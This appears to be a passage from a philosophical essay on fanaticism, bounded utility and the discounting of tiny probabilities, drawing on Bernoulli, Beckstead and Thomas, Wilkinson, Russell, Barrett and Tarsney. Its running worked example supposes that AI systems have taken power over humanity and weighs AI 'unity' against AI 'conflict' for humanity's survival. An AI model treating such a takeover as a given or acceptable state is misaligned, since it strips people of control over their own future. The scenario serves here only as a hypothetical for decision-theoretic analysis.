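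Whether a ceiling on utility is just strong risk aversion depends on what risk aversion is. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks it belongs in a separate function, which adjusts the probabilities and leaves the utilities alone. A cautious person might, for example, square the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome. AI unity's 0.5 chance of survival then counts as 0.25. AI conflict's 0.1 chance of avoiding extinction counts as 0.01, and its one-in-a-million chance of recovery counts as one in a trillion. If utility equals value, unity scores 0.25 and conflict about 1.01, so conflict is still ahead. More caution would put unity ahead, but a large enough prize would put conflict ahead again. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that on Buchak's theory even extreme risk aversion cannot replace a ceiling on utility, and that such a ceiling starts to look like a claim about value.

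### The worked example with a ceiling

A simple function with a ceiling is

u(x) = x / (x + K).

Utility is 0 for extinction and gets closer and closer to 1 as value grows. K is the value at which utility is halfway to the ceiling. If K is 1,000, subordinate survival has a utility of 1/1,001, or about 0.001, and human recovery has a utility of almost exactly 1. Recovery therefore has about a thousand times the utility of subordinate survival, although it has a trillion times the value. The scores are:

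AI unity: 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0005

AI conflict: (0.099999 × 0.001) + (10⁻⁶ × 1) ≈ 0.0001

Unity now scores about five times as high as conflict. Putting this function into the earlier break-even rule, a person should prefer conflict when

**Dr / De > s(V + K) / [K(V − s)].**

With the figures in the example, the right-hand side is about one in a thousand. Multiplying by the 0.4 rise in extinction risk gives a break-even chance of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,500, so a one-in-a-million chance is 400 times too small. For someone who maximises expected value, the break-even chance is 4 × 10⁻¹³.

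As V grows, the right-hand side falls towards s/K but never below it, so raising the value of recovery from a trillion to 10¹⁰⁰ would leave the break-even chance at one in 2,500. Logarithmic utility has no such limit, so a good enough recovery would justify conflict.

The verdict does depend heavily on K:

| K | Break-even chance | Better option at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻² | unity |
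| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | unity |
| 400,000 | 10⁻⁶ | equal |
| 10⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | conflict |
| 10¹² | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | conflict |

So accepting a ceiling settles very little by itself. Everything turns on whether K is above or below 400,000.

### What could fix K?

It would be circular to choose K so that unity wins and then cite K as the reason for preferring unity. This is a real risk because decision theorists usually infer a person's utilities from the gambles that person would accept. On that approach, saying that recovery has a thousand times the utility of secure subordinate survival just means that the person would give up secure survival for any chance of recovery better than one in a thousand, so the ratio can't justify that preference.

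Theories of value don't determine K either. As Wilkinson observes, totalism has no natural unit, so it doesn't single out any quantity of value as the halfway point.

A better method is to work out K from choices that involve no tiny probabilities. Suppose a coin toss will lead either to extinction or to the best future anyone could imagine. How good would a guaranteed future have to be for someone to be indifferent between it and the coin toss? If the answer is a thousand times as good as subordinate survival, K is 1,000. The person can then apply that figure to the AI case without having decided it first.

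But the coin toss identifies only the middle of the curve. If we replace x and K with their square roots, the new function is also halfway to its ceiling at 1,000, but its break-even chance is about 1.3 per cent, roughly thirty times as high. To help find the lower part of the curve, we can also ask what chance of a future worth 1,000, with extinction otherwise, would be as good as secure subordinate survival. The answer is about one in 500 with the original function and about one in 16 with the square roots. Unity is the better choice on both curves here, but most people would struggle to answer either question to within a factor of ten, let alone say whether their halfway point is nearer to a thousand or a billion.

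### Caution near the ceiling

A limit on utility makes people timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. With K at 1,000, a future worth a billion already has a utility of 0.999999. Someone who had secured that future would turn down any gamble with more than a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, however large the future it offered.

Caution about tiny probabilities may be prudent, but a limit on utility produces the same caution at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that brings ten billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. In a second toss, heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. If the value of ten billion happy years is close enough to the limit, the person must prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years.

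Something similar happens with humanity's future. Suppose humanity is equally likely to end up with a flourishing civilisation, worth a billion, or subordinate survival, worth one. A policy would make the civilisation a thousand times better but subordinate survival 1 per cent worse. With K at 1,000, the person rejects the policy, since the 1 per cent loss lowers utility about ten times as much as the thousandfold gain raises it. This is a serious drawback, because many people who would refuse to bet on a one-in-a-million recovery would welcome that policy.

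A ceiling on utility can also lead someone to act against the interests of everyone they are trying to help. Imagine a billion patients with a fatal disease. One treatment is certain to cure a thousand of them, chosen at random, which gives each patient a one-in-a-million chance. Another has a two-in-a-million chance of curing everyone and otherwise cures no one, so it gives each patient twice the chance of living. But a doctor whose utility is halfway to its ceiling once a thousand patients are cured will strongly prefer the first. Kosonen proves more generally that anyone who combines totalism with bounded utility will sometimes prefer an option that is better for no one and worse for some.

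The doctor, like someone who rejects the jackpot lottery, can reply that it matters whether anyone survives at all, not just each person's chance of surviving.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

How close a person is to the limit on utility depends on what else the universe contains. Totalism counts the past and distant parts of the universe towards the total, even though nobody can change them.

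Philosophers have long objected to judging the world by people's average welfare, because whether to have a child could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson turns this "Egyptology objection" against bounded utility. It seems that adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options should never change which option is better. Wilkinson calls this principle Background Independence, and the function x / (x + K) violates it.

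Let B be the value that exists elsewhere whatever happens to humanity. The person now compares u(B), u(B + s) and u(B + V), and should prefer conflict when

**Dr / De > s(B + V + K) / [(V − s)(B + K)].**

With B at zero, this is the same rule as before. With B at 10¹⁵ and K still at 1,000, the break-even chance falls back to about 4 × 10⁻¹³, the same as for someone who maximises expected value. The person then prefers conflict by an enormous margin. The utility curve is almost straight over the trillion units above a quadrillion, and someone with a straight utility function is neutral about risk.

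Adding to B, the value elsewhere, has exactly the same effect in the rule as raising K by the same amount, so at one chance in a million the tie comes when B is about 399,000. The real Egypt is too small to matter, because the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived add up to only ten units, if one unit is ten billion lives of similar quality. But an alien civilisation of ten billion people that lasted a billion years would be worth ten million units. If only one of two people believes in aliens, they could therefore disagree about whether to prefer conflict, even if they agree about what an AI war would do, how good each result would be and where the ceiling is.

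The dependence can even lead to the kind of long-shot bet that the ceiling was supposed to prevent. In a case from Beckstead and Thomas, people live in a utopia whose records describe an equally splendid past. The historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation forged the records to hide its horrors. One policy would benefit everyone alive if the records are genuine. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the records are forged. Suppose the world's total value is a billion units if the records are genuine and one unit if they are forged, and the conspiracy theory has one chance in a billion of being true. With K at 1,000, a tenth of a unit from the second policy adds about ten times as much expected utility as ten units from the first, so the ceiling favors the policy that helps only if the conspiracy theory is true.

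### When distant events share the same odds

Beckstead and Thomas have a more general argument, which applies to every timid view. It concerns a choice between two local projects when the value of a distant galaxy depends on the same chance events as the projects do. The probabilities and values here are chosen to suit K = 1,000:

| | Chance 0.5 | Chance 0.0000005 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the distant galaxy | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 0 |
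| Value added by the large project | 10¹⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| Value added by the small project | 0 | 10¹⁰ | 0 |

Nobody can affect the distant galaxy. The large project is a million times as likely to succeed as the small one, and would do a million times as much good. A person with bounded utility still prefers the small project. This is because the large project succeeds only when the distant galaxy is already flourishing and total utility is almost at its limit, while the small project succeeds when there would otherwise be nothing.

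A person who puts a ceiling on utility might try to respect Background Independence by ignoring whatever fixed value exists elsewhere. Wilkinson's Indology objection is aimed at anyone who tries to do this while rejecting fanaticism. Suppose such a person would not give up a sure gain for a tiny chance of any prize, whatever had happened in the past. But they are unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that historians understand less well than Egypt. The sure gain raises the world's total value to a given level only if the total would otherwise fall just short. The long shot, if it pays off, can do so even if the total would have fallen far short. When the person's uncertainty about the Indus Valley has a wide enough spread of the right shape, the long shot gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level and a better chance of reaching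 some. It then stochastically dominates the sure gain, so the person has to prefer it.

But the person also knows that years of research into the Indus Valley would stop them preferring the long shot to the sure gain, no matter how much past value the research revealed. Wilkinson finds this even more absurd than the dependence on Egypt. Someone with the function x / (x + K) avoids this absurdity only by accepting the original Egyptology objection, since what they learn about the past can affect which option they prefer.

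### Do these arguments prove fanaticism?

Russell thinks that neither argument succeeds as it stands, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism.

The argument about the distant galaxy relies on Separability, the principle that the better of two local options stays better whatever happens far away, even if chance events link the two places. Russell shows that if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability contradicts stochastic dominance. The proof uses a lottery like the St Petersburg game and two others that are each slightly worse. By Separability, having the best lottery both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than having one of the worse lotteries in each place. But linking the coin flips in the right way can make both arrangements always produce the same number of lives.

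The Indology objection relies on the principle that if one option would not be better than another under any answer to some question, it is not better before the answer is known. Fanatics themselves break this principle when they rank the Blue Plus game above Green, even though they would trade any result of Blue Plus for Green. So a premise that Wilkinson uses to support fanaticism can also refute it.

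As with Anteriority, a fanatic can limit the principles to finite cases, where they do support fanaticism, given some other assumptions. Russell raises the familiar doubt about whether the limited versions have any justification of their own. That weakens the argument, but in the example of the two projects, which has only three possible states, choosing the small project still looks like a mistake.

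Russell also describes two ways to keep a ceiling without letting fixed value elsewhere affect the choice. One is to give humanity's part of the universe and the rest of it separate ceilings, and to add the two utilities together. B then no longer affects the comparison, and the break-even chance stays at one in 2,500. However, moving happy people from one region to the other can then make the world better or worse, even if every life stays the same, because one region may be much closer to its ceiling than the other. The result also depends on where the regions end. If a recovered civilisation occupied a million galaxies and each had its own ceiling, its utility could be about a million instead of one. The break-even chance would fall to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and conflict would again be the better choice.

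The other way is to change the shape of the curve. With the function u(x) = 1 − 2^(−x/K), adding a fixed B shrinks every difference in utility by the same proportion, so it never changes the choice. If K is 1,000, the break-even chance is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ whether or not there are aliens. But this function has no lower limit, so outcomes worse than extinction can have enormous negative utilities. An outcome worth −20,000 has a utility of about minus a million, and one worth −100,000 has a utility of about −10³⁰. A person who uses this function is therefore still fanatical about bad outcomes, though not about good ones. Russell proves that, given a few other plausible principles, anyone who accepts Background Independence must be fanatical about either good outcomes or bad ones.

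### Should it matter whether anyone else is out there?

Some people will reply that distant value should make a difference. In a case called the Great Escape, a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years. Humanity can build only one spacecraft, which could carry a few people to another star, and must choose between two designs. The first works only if a certain physical theory is true, and the second only if a rival theory is true. Scientists think the two theories are equally likely. If the first theory is true, the universe is so large that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, too far away for humans ever to meet. If the second is true, the universe is fairly small and humans are probably alone in it.

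Both designs give everyone the same chance of survival, but it seems reasonable to prefer the second, and perhaps to pay a little more for it. If people choose the first design and turn out to be alone, the universe will be lifeless forever, whereas if the second fails, there are almost certainly others to carry on.

This is a good reply to the claim that distant lives can never be relevant. It also explains why someone might prefer unity among AI systems if humanity is alone, but conflict if a thousand civilisations are flourishing elsewhere. If humans are the only intelligent life, an AI war puts everything at risk.

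The reply doesn't justify everything the bounded function implies, however. The Great Escape shows that it can be reasonable to care whether the universe contains any flourishing life, but it gives no reason to bet on a forged history or to choose the small project over the large one. And many people who fear human extinction would find little comfort in learning that aliens are doing well. They care about humanity in particular, so they have a reason to put a separate limit on the utility of its future.

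A simpler response is to count only the value that one can still affect. B is then zero, however many aliens there are, and the person with K at 1,000 prefers unity. Beckstead and Thomas note that philosophers have found problems with this proposal. One is that what a person can affect changes over time. Suppose humanity is about to enjoy a golden age worth a million units, after which it will face the choice in the worked example. Before the golden age, a person counts its value, so the break-even chance is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and they plan to prefer conflict. Once it is over, it no longer counts, so the break-even chance rises to 4 × 10⁻⁴ and the same person prefers unity, although they have learned nothing new and still care about the same things.

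## The case for ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to resist the long shot is to ignore its one-in-a-million chance rather than cap the utility of the trillion-unit prize. People do something like this all the time, for instance when they plan a walk without thinking about meteorites. Small-probability discounting turns this habit into a rule for rational choice, but the rule is hard to specify.

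### Three centuries of thresholds

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli invented the St Petersburg game in 1713 and proposed this solution to its paradox the following year. He wrote in a letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, 2013). For the same reason, he thought a ticket in a lottery with one or two huge prizes was worth less than its share of the prize money.

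His uncle Jakob had earlier called an event morally certain if its probability is so close to certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is just as close to zero. According to *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010), Jakob wanted magistrates to fix the threshold for moral certainty, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1,000, so that judges could not favour one side.

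In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer sent Nicolaus Bernoulli a rival solution, an early version of a ceiling on utility. Cramer supposed that no sum above about 17 million coins would please him more than 17 million, which cuts the value of the game to 13 coins. Bernoulli replied that sensible people refuse to pay 20 coins to play because they regard the loss as certain, not because of such a ceiling. In Cramer's version, which pays 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, the chance of winning more than 20 is 1 in 32, so these people must be treating 1 in 32 as zero. Bernoulli calculated that the game is then worth 2 coins. Four years later he raised the figure to 2½ by including the 16-coin prize, which also has a 1 in 32 chance.

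He admitted that the limit is imprecise, and that there is no more reason to ignore a chance of 1 in 100 than a chance of 1 in 99. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much money would still please him, but could never tell at what point a probability becomes zero.

Later writers suggested much lower thresholds. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, reports that the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet based their thresholds on everyday risks that people routinely ignore, and that Monton's threshold is lower still. The philosopher Nicholas Smith revived the approach in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) to deal with the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game. He did not set a single threshold for every decision.

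| Who | Threshold | Drops a one-in-a-million recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli (1728) | 1 in 32 | yes |
| Buffon (1777) | 1 in 10,000 | yes |
| Condorcet (1785) | 1 in 144,768 | yes |
| Smith (2014) | no single figure | left open |
| Monton (2019) | 1 in 2 quadrillion | no |

The highest of these thresholds is more than 60 trillion times the lowest. A one-in-a-million chance of human recovery after an AI war is about the chance of tossing twenty tails in a row, and two billion times Monton's threshold. Someone who adopts his figure and otherwise maximises expected value will therefore prefer AI conflict. They can still turn down the mugger in Bostrom's dialogue, because Pascal puts the chance of being paid at one in 10 quadrillion, which is below Monton's threshold. Discounting at this threshold therefore supports the distinction a defender of conflict would like to draw between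 AI conflict and the mugger's offer.

Observing which probabilities people ignore does not settle which ones they should ignore. Neugebauer asked experimental subjects what they would pay for versions of the St Petersburg game that stopped after different numbers of tosses. Allowing more than six tosses made no difference to their offers, and Neugebauer concludes that they neglected any outcome with a chance of 1 in 64 or less. That threshold is too high, because anyone who followed it would ignore the risk of death in Russian roulette with a 64-chamber revolver.

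### One in a million on the road

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that people should often give priority to the far future. They try to answer the complaint that this means chasing tiny probabilities by pointing to ordinary risks of the same size as the chance of recovery in the worked example. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper illustrates the complaint with a choice between spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and spending it on something almost certain to help many people.

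The comparison shows that a one-in-a-million chance can be worth acting on, but not how much to give up for it. Wearing a seatbelt takes a driver almost no effort, whereas AI conflict adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* makes a similar reply, accepting that helmets and seatbelts are sensible but denying that this justifies every sacrifice at those odds.

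A driver also takes the risk repeatedly, whereas an AI war would probably happen once. At one in a million per 500 miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years runs a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, and wearing a seatbelt is a policy for reducing that total. But this reply also creates a problem for thresholds. By Buffon's figure, the driver should ignore the risk of each journey but take the risk of a lifetime of driving seriously, even though the lifetime risk is only the sum of the risks of each journey.

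### States, outcomes and tails

What is it, exactly, that has to be improbable before a person may ignore it?

State discounting ignores states of the world whose probability falls below a threshold. A state is a set of circumstances that settles what each option would lead to. Suppose a war would have a one in a million chance of disabling every AI system and leaving people in charge. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, state discounting ignores this possibility. Conflict then scores about 0.1 and unity 0.5, so unity is better.

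Outcome discounting removes very improbable results from each option separately. Under conflict, recovery has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so it is removed, and the probabilities of extinction and subordinate survival are scaled up slightly so that they sum to 1. The scores are the same as before.

Both methods depend on how finely someone describes the possibilities. Suppose people could recover after a war in a thousand ways. In one, the fighting destroys the chip factories. In another, two systems corrupt each other's software. Each leads to a slightly different civilisation and has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so together they give people a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ per outcome excludes all thousand. If the person had described them all as one outcome, "recovery", the whole 1 in 1,000 would have counted and conflict would have scored about a billion, even though the war is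 the same. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories which ignore improbable states cannot escape this dependence on how people divide up the possibilities.

If the divisions are fine enough, every outcome falls below the threshold and nothing remains to compare. A discounter can avoid that by ignoring only the least probable outcomes, up to a fixed total probability of, say, 1 in 10,000. But in the original example, someone could divide subordinate survival into a billion slightly different histories, each less probable than recovery. The discounter would then reach the limit by ignoring some of those histories, and would still have to count the one-in-a-million chance of recovery.

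The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that nobody can rationally neglect small probabilities. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) cites his paper, among others, for the point that state and outcome discounting easily conflict with dominance, the principle that a person should not choose an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. Suppose two plans differ only in a one-in-a-million state, where the second plan leads to recovery and the first does not. A state discounter ranks them equally, though dominance favors the second. Using the ignored states to break ties solves this case, but outcome discounting has a worse problem.

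Suppose AI rulers offer people two settlements, each depending on a coin toss. On heads, both give ordinary subordinate survival, worth 1 unit. On tails, the plain settlement gives 1.5 units, and the generous one gives between 2 and 3, with the exact amount depending on which of 100,000 numbered balls is drawn from an urn. The generous settlement is never worse and is better half the time, but each of its good results has a probability of only 1 in 200,000. Someone who uses outcome discounting with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 ignores all of those results, values the generous settlement at 1 and the plain one at 1.25, and picks the plain one.

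Tail discounting avoids both problems. It arranges an option's possible results from worst to best and cuts a fixed amount of probability from each end. With a cut of 1 in 10,000, AI conflict loses its chance of recovery, along with a small part of the probability of subordinate survival at the top and of extinction at the bottom. AI conflict then scores just under 0.1, and unity still scores 0.5. How the results are described no longer matters, because the thousand routes to recovery would together fill the best 1 in 1,000 of the range, and the cut would leave nine-tenths of them in place. Using the discarded tails to break ties prevents the clash with dominance.

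### Paying to ignore the evidence

Even tail discounting can lead people to waste money, because it violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom implies that if X is better than Y, then a 1 in 1,000 chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of Y, with Z otherwise. Discounters violate this because mixing in Z can push a probability below the threshold at which they ignore it. Kosonen thinks the resulting problem, the Independence Money Pump, is a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities.

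For example, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI systems are fragile because they all rely on a few factories. A war would give people a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovery if the systems are fragile and no chance if they are not, so the overall chance is one in a million. Suppose also that an investigation will soon reveal whether the systems are fragile.

Someone who ignores the 1-in-10,000 tails of a distribution of outcomes will prefer conflict if an investigation finds that the systems are fragile, since the chance of recovery is then well above the threshold. Before the investigation, a plan to accept conflict only if the systems are fragile adds a one-in-a-million chance of recovery, which the person ignores. They therefore prefer a plan of unity whatever the investigation finds, and will pay a little to commit to it. If the systems prove fragile, they will pay again to cancel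 the commitment. If not, they will have paid to commit to what they would have chosen anyway. In both cases, they lose money and end up with the outcome they would have had without paying.

Thinking ahead does not solve the problem. Barrett describes a version in which people can predict their own choices and can either pay to decide now or decide later for free. In the AI case, the person foresees that they would choose conflict if they learned that the systems were fragile. So they pay to settle on unity before the investigation's report arrives, although they could have waited and chosen unity for free. They could also resolve to ignore the report, but then they would have to refuse a gamble that their own rule requires them to take.

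### A small change in a larger chance

The argument so far has assumed that humans can recover only if AI systems are in conflict. Tarsney thinks that discussions of fanaticism focus too much on cases like this, where one option has no chance of the hugely valuable outcome. A political candidate usually has a fair chance of winning without any one person's vote, and that vote improves the chance very slightly. Likewise, humanity might survive without efforts to prevent extinction, or go extinct despite them.

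Suppose, then, that people might also recover under AI unity:

| Outcome | Value | Chance under AI unity | Chance under AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Subordinate survival | 1 | 0.5 | 0.099999 |
| Human recovery | 10¹² | 0.1 | 0.100001 |

Conflict still adds 0.4 to the risk of extinction and one in a million to the chance of recovery, and its advantage in expected value is still about a million units. It also seems as bad a choice as before, since it cuts humanity's chance of surviving in any form from 60 per cent to 20 per cent. Tarsney expects that anyone who finds expected value reasoning fanatical in the simple kind of case will also find it fanatical in this kind.

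But no outcome here is improbable, so outcome discounting drops nothing. Tail discounting with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ removes that much probability from the best outcome of both options, leaving recovery with a probability of 0.0999 under unity and 0.099901 under conflict. The difference of one in a million remains, and conflict still comes out ahead by about a million units.

State discounting could favour either unity or conflict. If conflict would lead to recovery in every circumstance in which unity would, plus one more with a probability of one in a million, the person can ignore the extra circumstance and choose unity. But the circumstances in which people would recover under unity may be quite different from those in which they would recover under conflict. Then no circumstance need be improbable, and state discounting favours conflict, even though the chance of recovery under each option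 is the same as before.

Tarsney describes a rule that does choose unity here. Quantile discounting lines up the results of each option from worst to best and compares them position by position:

| Position, from worst (0) to best (1) | AI unity | AI conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | extinction | extinction |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | subordinate survival | extinction |
| 0.8 to 0.899999 | subordinate survival | subordinate survival |
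| 0.899999 to 0.9 | subordinate survival | human recovery |
| 0.9 to 1 | human recovery | human recovery |

Under quantile discounting, a person prefers one option to another if it is better over more than some part of the range, say a tenth, and worse over less than some smaller part, say 1 in 10,000. Unity is better than conflict over 40 per cent of the range and worse over one millionth of it, so the person prefers unity, however good recovery would be. The same is true in the original example, where the two proportions are the same.

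### Why full protection leads in a circle

Quantile discounting satisfies a stronger form of anti-fanaticism, which Tarsney calls General Anti-Fanaticism. Under this principle, there is some improvement and some small probability for which adding that improvement to every possible outcome is always preferable to shifting that much probability, or less, from any worse outcome to any better one. This holds whether the better outcome starts with no chance, a 10 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance.

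Tarsney proves that anyone who meets this requirement will have circular preferences, given the modest assumptions that every outcome could be at least a little better and that a person should prefer the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one.

To keep the illustration short, suppose someone ignores shifts in probability of up to 1 in 4. There are four equally likely states, and each state's number is how many steps better it is than some starting point.

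| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and B can both be reached from a prospect that gives 0 in State 1 and 5 in the other states. Raising State 1 alone from 0 to 5 gives A, and raising every state by one step gives B. The anti-fanatic always prefers a sure improvement to a 1-in-4 chance of an improvement, however large, and so prefers B to A. The same reasoning makes C better than B, D better than C, and E better than D. But E is worse than A in every state, so the anti-fanatic also prefers A to E, and the preferences form a cycle.

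With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the proof uses 10,000 states and 10,000 swaps. Each swap makes life slightly better in almost every possible future but adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of a great loss, so after the last swap a great loss is certain.

This objection to anti-fanaticism is more serious than the spectrum argument against refusing long shots, because it assumes neither transitivity nor any view about which trade-offs between size and probability are reasonable. The anti-fanatic can still accept cyclic preferences. Tarsney notes that someone who ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, which would be hard for anyone to exploit. He still thinks cyclic preferences are too much to accept, and his proof is hard to fault because its assumptions are so weak that the only natural one to give up is the ban on cycles.

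People with bounded utility rank every option by a single number, so their preferences are never circular. The proof therefore implies that they cannot be fully anti-fanatical if better outcomes always have higher utility. With K set to 1,000, the function x / (x + K) still gives unity higher expected utility in the new example, because the changes in probability are the same as in the old one. The function behaves differently when a very good future is already likely.

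Suppose humanity has a 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction and will otherwise enjoy a future worth a trillion units. People today can either have one extra unit of value for certain or reduce the risk by one in a million. The extra unit adds almost nothing to the utility of a future so close to the ceiling, so it matters only if extinction follows. Reducing the risk adds about ten times as much expected utility. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 10 billion, reducing it by one in a trillion would also add about ten times as much expected utility as the sure unit. For any probability, however small, there is a similar case in which a person with this utility function would give up the sure unit to reduce the risk by that amount.

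The proof does not apply if utility reaches its upper limit rather than only approaching it. If utility stops rising once an outcome is worth ten trillion units, raising every outcome to that level is an improvement that no gamble can beat. But someone with this utility function is indifferent between a future worth ten trillion units and any better one, even when both are certain, which Tarsney does not find at all plausible.

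Cibinel (2023) poses a similar dilemma for discounters in particular, arguing that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities produces either verdicts much like the fanatic's or cyclic preferences. Tail discounting produces the near-fanatical verdicts in the new example, and quantile discounting produces the cyclic preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context brings back one problem or the other.

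### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett uses "moderation" for any view that rejects fanaticism, and defends it by comparing it with fanaticism. On this account, the paradoxes facing people who ignore very small probabilities are no reason to prefer fanaticism if fanatics face equally bad ones.

Barrett thinks that money pumps favour moderation, or at worst favour neither side. Barrett points out that a fanatic who would swap any result of one St Petersburg game for another game not yet played, as with Blue Plus and Green, would pay any finite sum to do so. A discounter avoids this trap by ignoring the very unlikely prizes that make such games so attractive.

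That seems too generous to discounting. The fanatic's trap requires a game with infinitely many possible results, while the discounter's requires only a few outcomes and an investigation into some factories. Barrett also acknowledges that bounded utility can avoid both traps, but objects that it has absurd implications when a world's value is already close to the upper bound. So the comparison is a good answer to fanatics, but a weaker one to people who would rather bound utility.

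Barrett is most attracted to *difference-making discounting* when the prize already has a fair chance. This method takes what would happen regardless of a person's choice as the baseline, and applies tail discounting to the difference each option makes. Barrett's example compares a research project that has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives with a charity that will certainly save a thousand. Ordinary tail discounting favours the charity, but it favours the research if there is already a separate 1 per cent chance of 10²⁷ lives. Difference-making discounting favours the charity either way, because the research still has only a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of making a difference.

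With AI unity as the baseline, this rule rejects conflict in the new example if war would lead to recovery in one more circumstance in a million and change no other recoveries. But a war among AI systems would change almost everything that came after it. If recovery under conflict were independent of recovery under unity, war would have about a 9 per cent chance of causing a recovery that would not otherwise have happened, and about a 9 per cent chance of preventing one that would have. Neither chance is small enough to ignore, and the first is larger by one in a million, so conflict is again the preferred option. Tarsney raises the same possibility about efforts to prevent extinction, which might have large and almost equal chances of preventing a catastrophe and of causing one.

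The rule also produces short cycles of preference. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 20 and someone is certain to receive $1 million. They will pay to swap this for a 95 per cent chance of $1 million plus a sure $50, because they ignore a loss of 5 percentage points. From this new baseline, they will pay to swap again, for a 90 per cent chance plus a sure $100. Returning to the certain $1 million would then raise their chance by 10 percentage points, which is too much to ignore, so they pay a third time and are back where they started. Barrett accepts these problems, along with some violations of stochastic dominance, because the rule fits most people's judgements about long shots.

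Barrett's answer to the spectrum argument is more persuasive. In the devil's series of trades, it seems arbitrary to single out one cut of a tenth of one per cent as the one no prize can make up for. Barrett compares this to removing grains of sand from a heap. No single grain seems to make the difference, yet a few grains are clearly not a heap. The line between probabilities that matter and those too small to matter may be vague in the same way, so that no single cut seems to cross it although the whole series plainly does. This would explain why each trade looks good and the last ticket looks worthless. It also fits Nicolaus Bernoulli's admission that the limit has some latitude, and makes better sense than a threshold of exactly 1 in 144,768.

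A vague threshold has clear cases on either side and unclear ones between them. The mugger's one in 10 quadrillion is below every numerical threshold in the table. One in a million is below Condorcet's threshold but far above Monton's. A moderate can therefore be confident that Pascal should have kept his wallet and still not know whether a one-in-a-million chance of human recovery is small enough to ignore.

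## The case that rationality permits either answer

Perhaps nobody can say exactly which chances are too small to matter because rationality leaves people some choice about it. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a view like this, called Constrained Permissivism. A rational person may maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility. They may also leave some comparisons between safe bets and long shots undecided. But they cannot rationally be fanatical, because of the trap with the games Blue Plus and Green, or accept fully general anti-fanaticism, because it leads to circular preferences.

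This rules out maximising expected value as a policy for every conceivable choice, but it allows almost everything the policy recommends. A person's utility could rise in direct proportion to value until the world contained Graham's number of blissful billion-year lives, a number far too large to write out, and level off only after that. The person with logarithmic utility breaks the rules, but could fix this by adding a ceiling far above a trillion units, and would still prefer AI unity in the worked example.

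Suppose two people accept every figure in that example. Both use the function x / (x + K), but K is 1,000 for the first person, who prefers unity, and a billion for the second, who prefers conflict. Both functions always rise but have a ceiling, so Constrained Permissivism allows both. If Tarsney is right, neither person is irrational, and no further fact about AI wars or the value of recovery would have to make them agree.

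### Having no preference

A third person might have no preference between unity and conflict without thinking them equally good. Someone who finds two hotels equally good will pick whichever one adds a free breakfast, but someone who can't choose between careers in medicine and music will usually still be torn if the music job pays £50 more. Similarly, the third person might still be torn between unity and conflict after learning that life under AI rule would be 1 per cent better than they had thought.

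The usual objection to such incomplete preferences is that they let people end up worse off than necessary. Suppose this person can sign a treaty that would secure AI unity. If they decline, they will have to choose between conflict and a second treaty, which offers the same chance of survival but a slightly worse life under AI rule. Because they have no preference between conflict and either treaty, they may decline the first and then sign the second, leaving them with a worse version of what they turned down.

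Tarsney replies that these preferences only allow the bad sequence, whereas a fanatic's preferences require one. To rule the sequence out, he treats preferences as a kind of intention. Preferring conflict to the second treaty means intending not to sign it in any final choice where conflict is available. A rational person must also rule out any action that belongs only to stochastically dominated plans. Declining the first treaty and signing the second is a dominated plan, because signing the first would have been better. So anyone who declines the first treaty must intend to choose conflict over the second. Their intentions may later change, but so may those of people with complete preferences.

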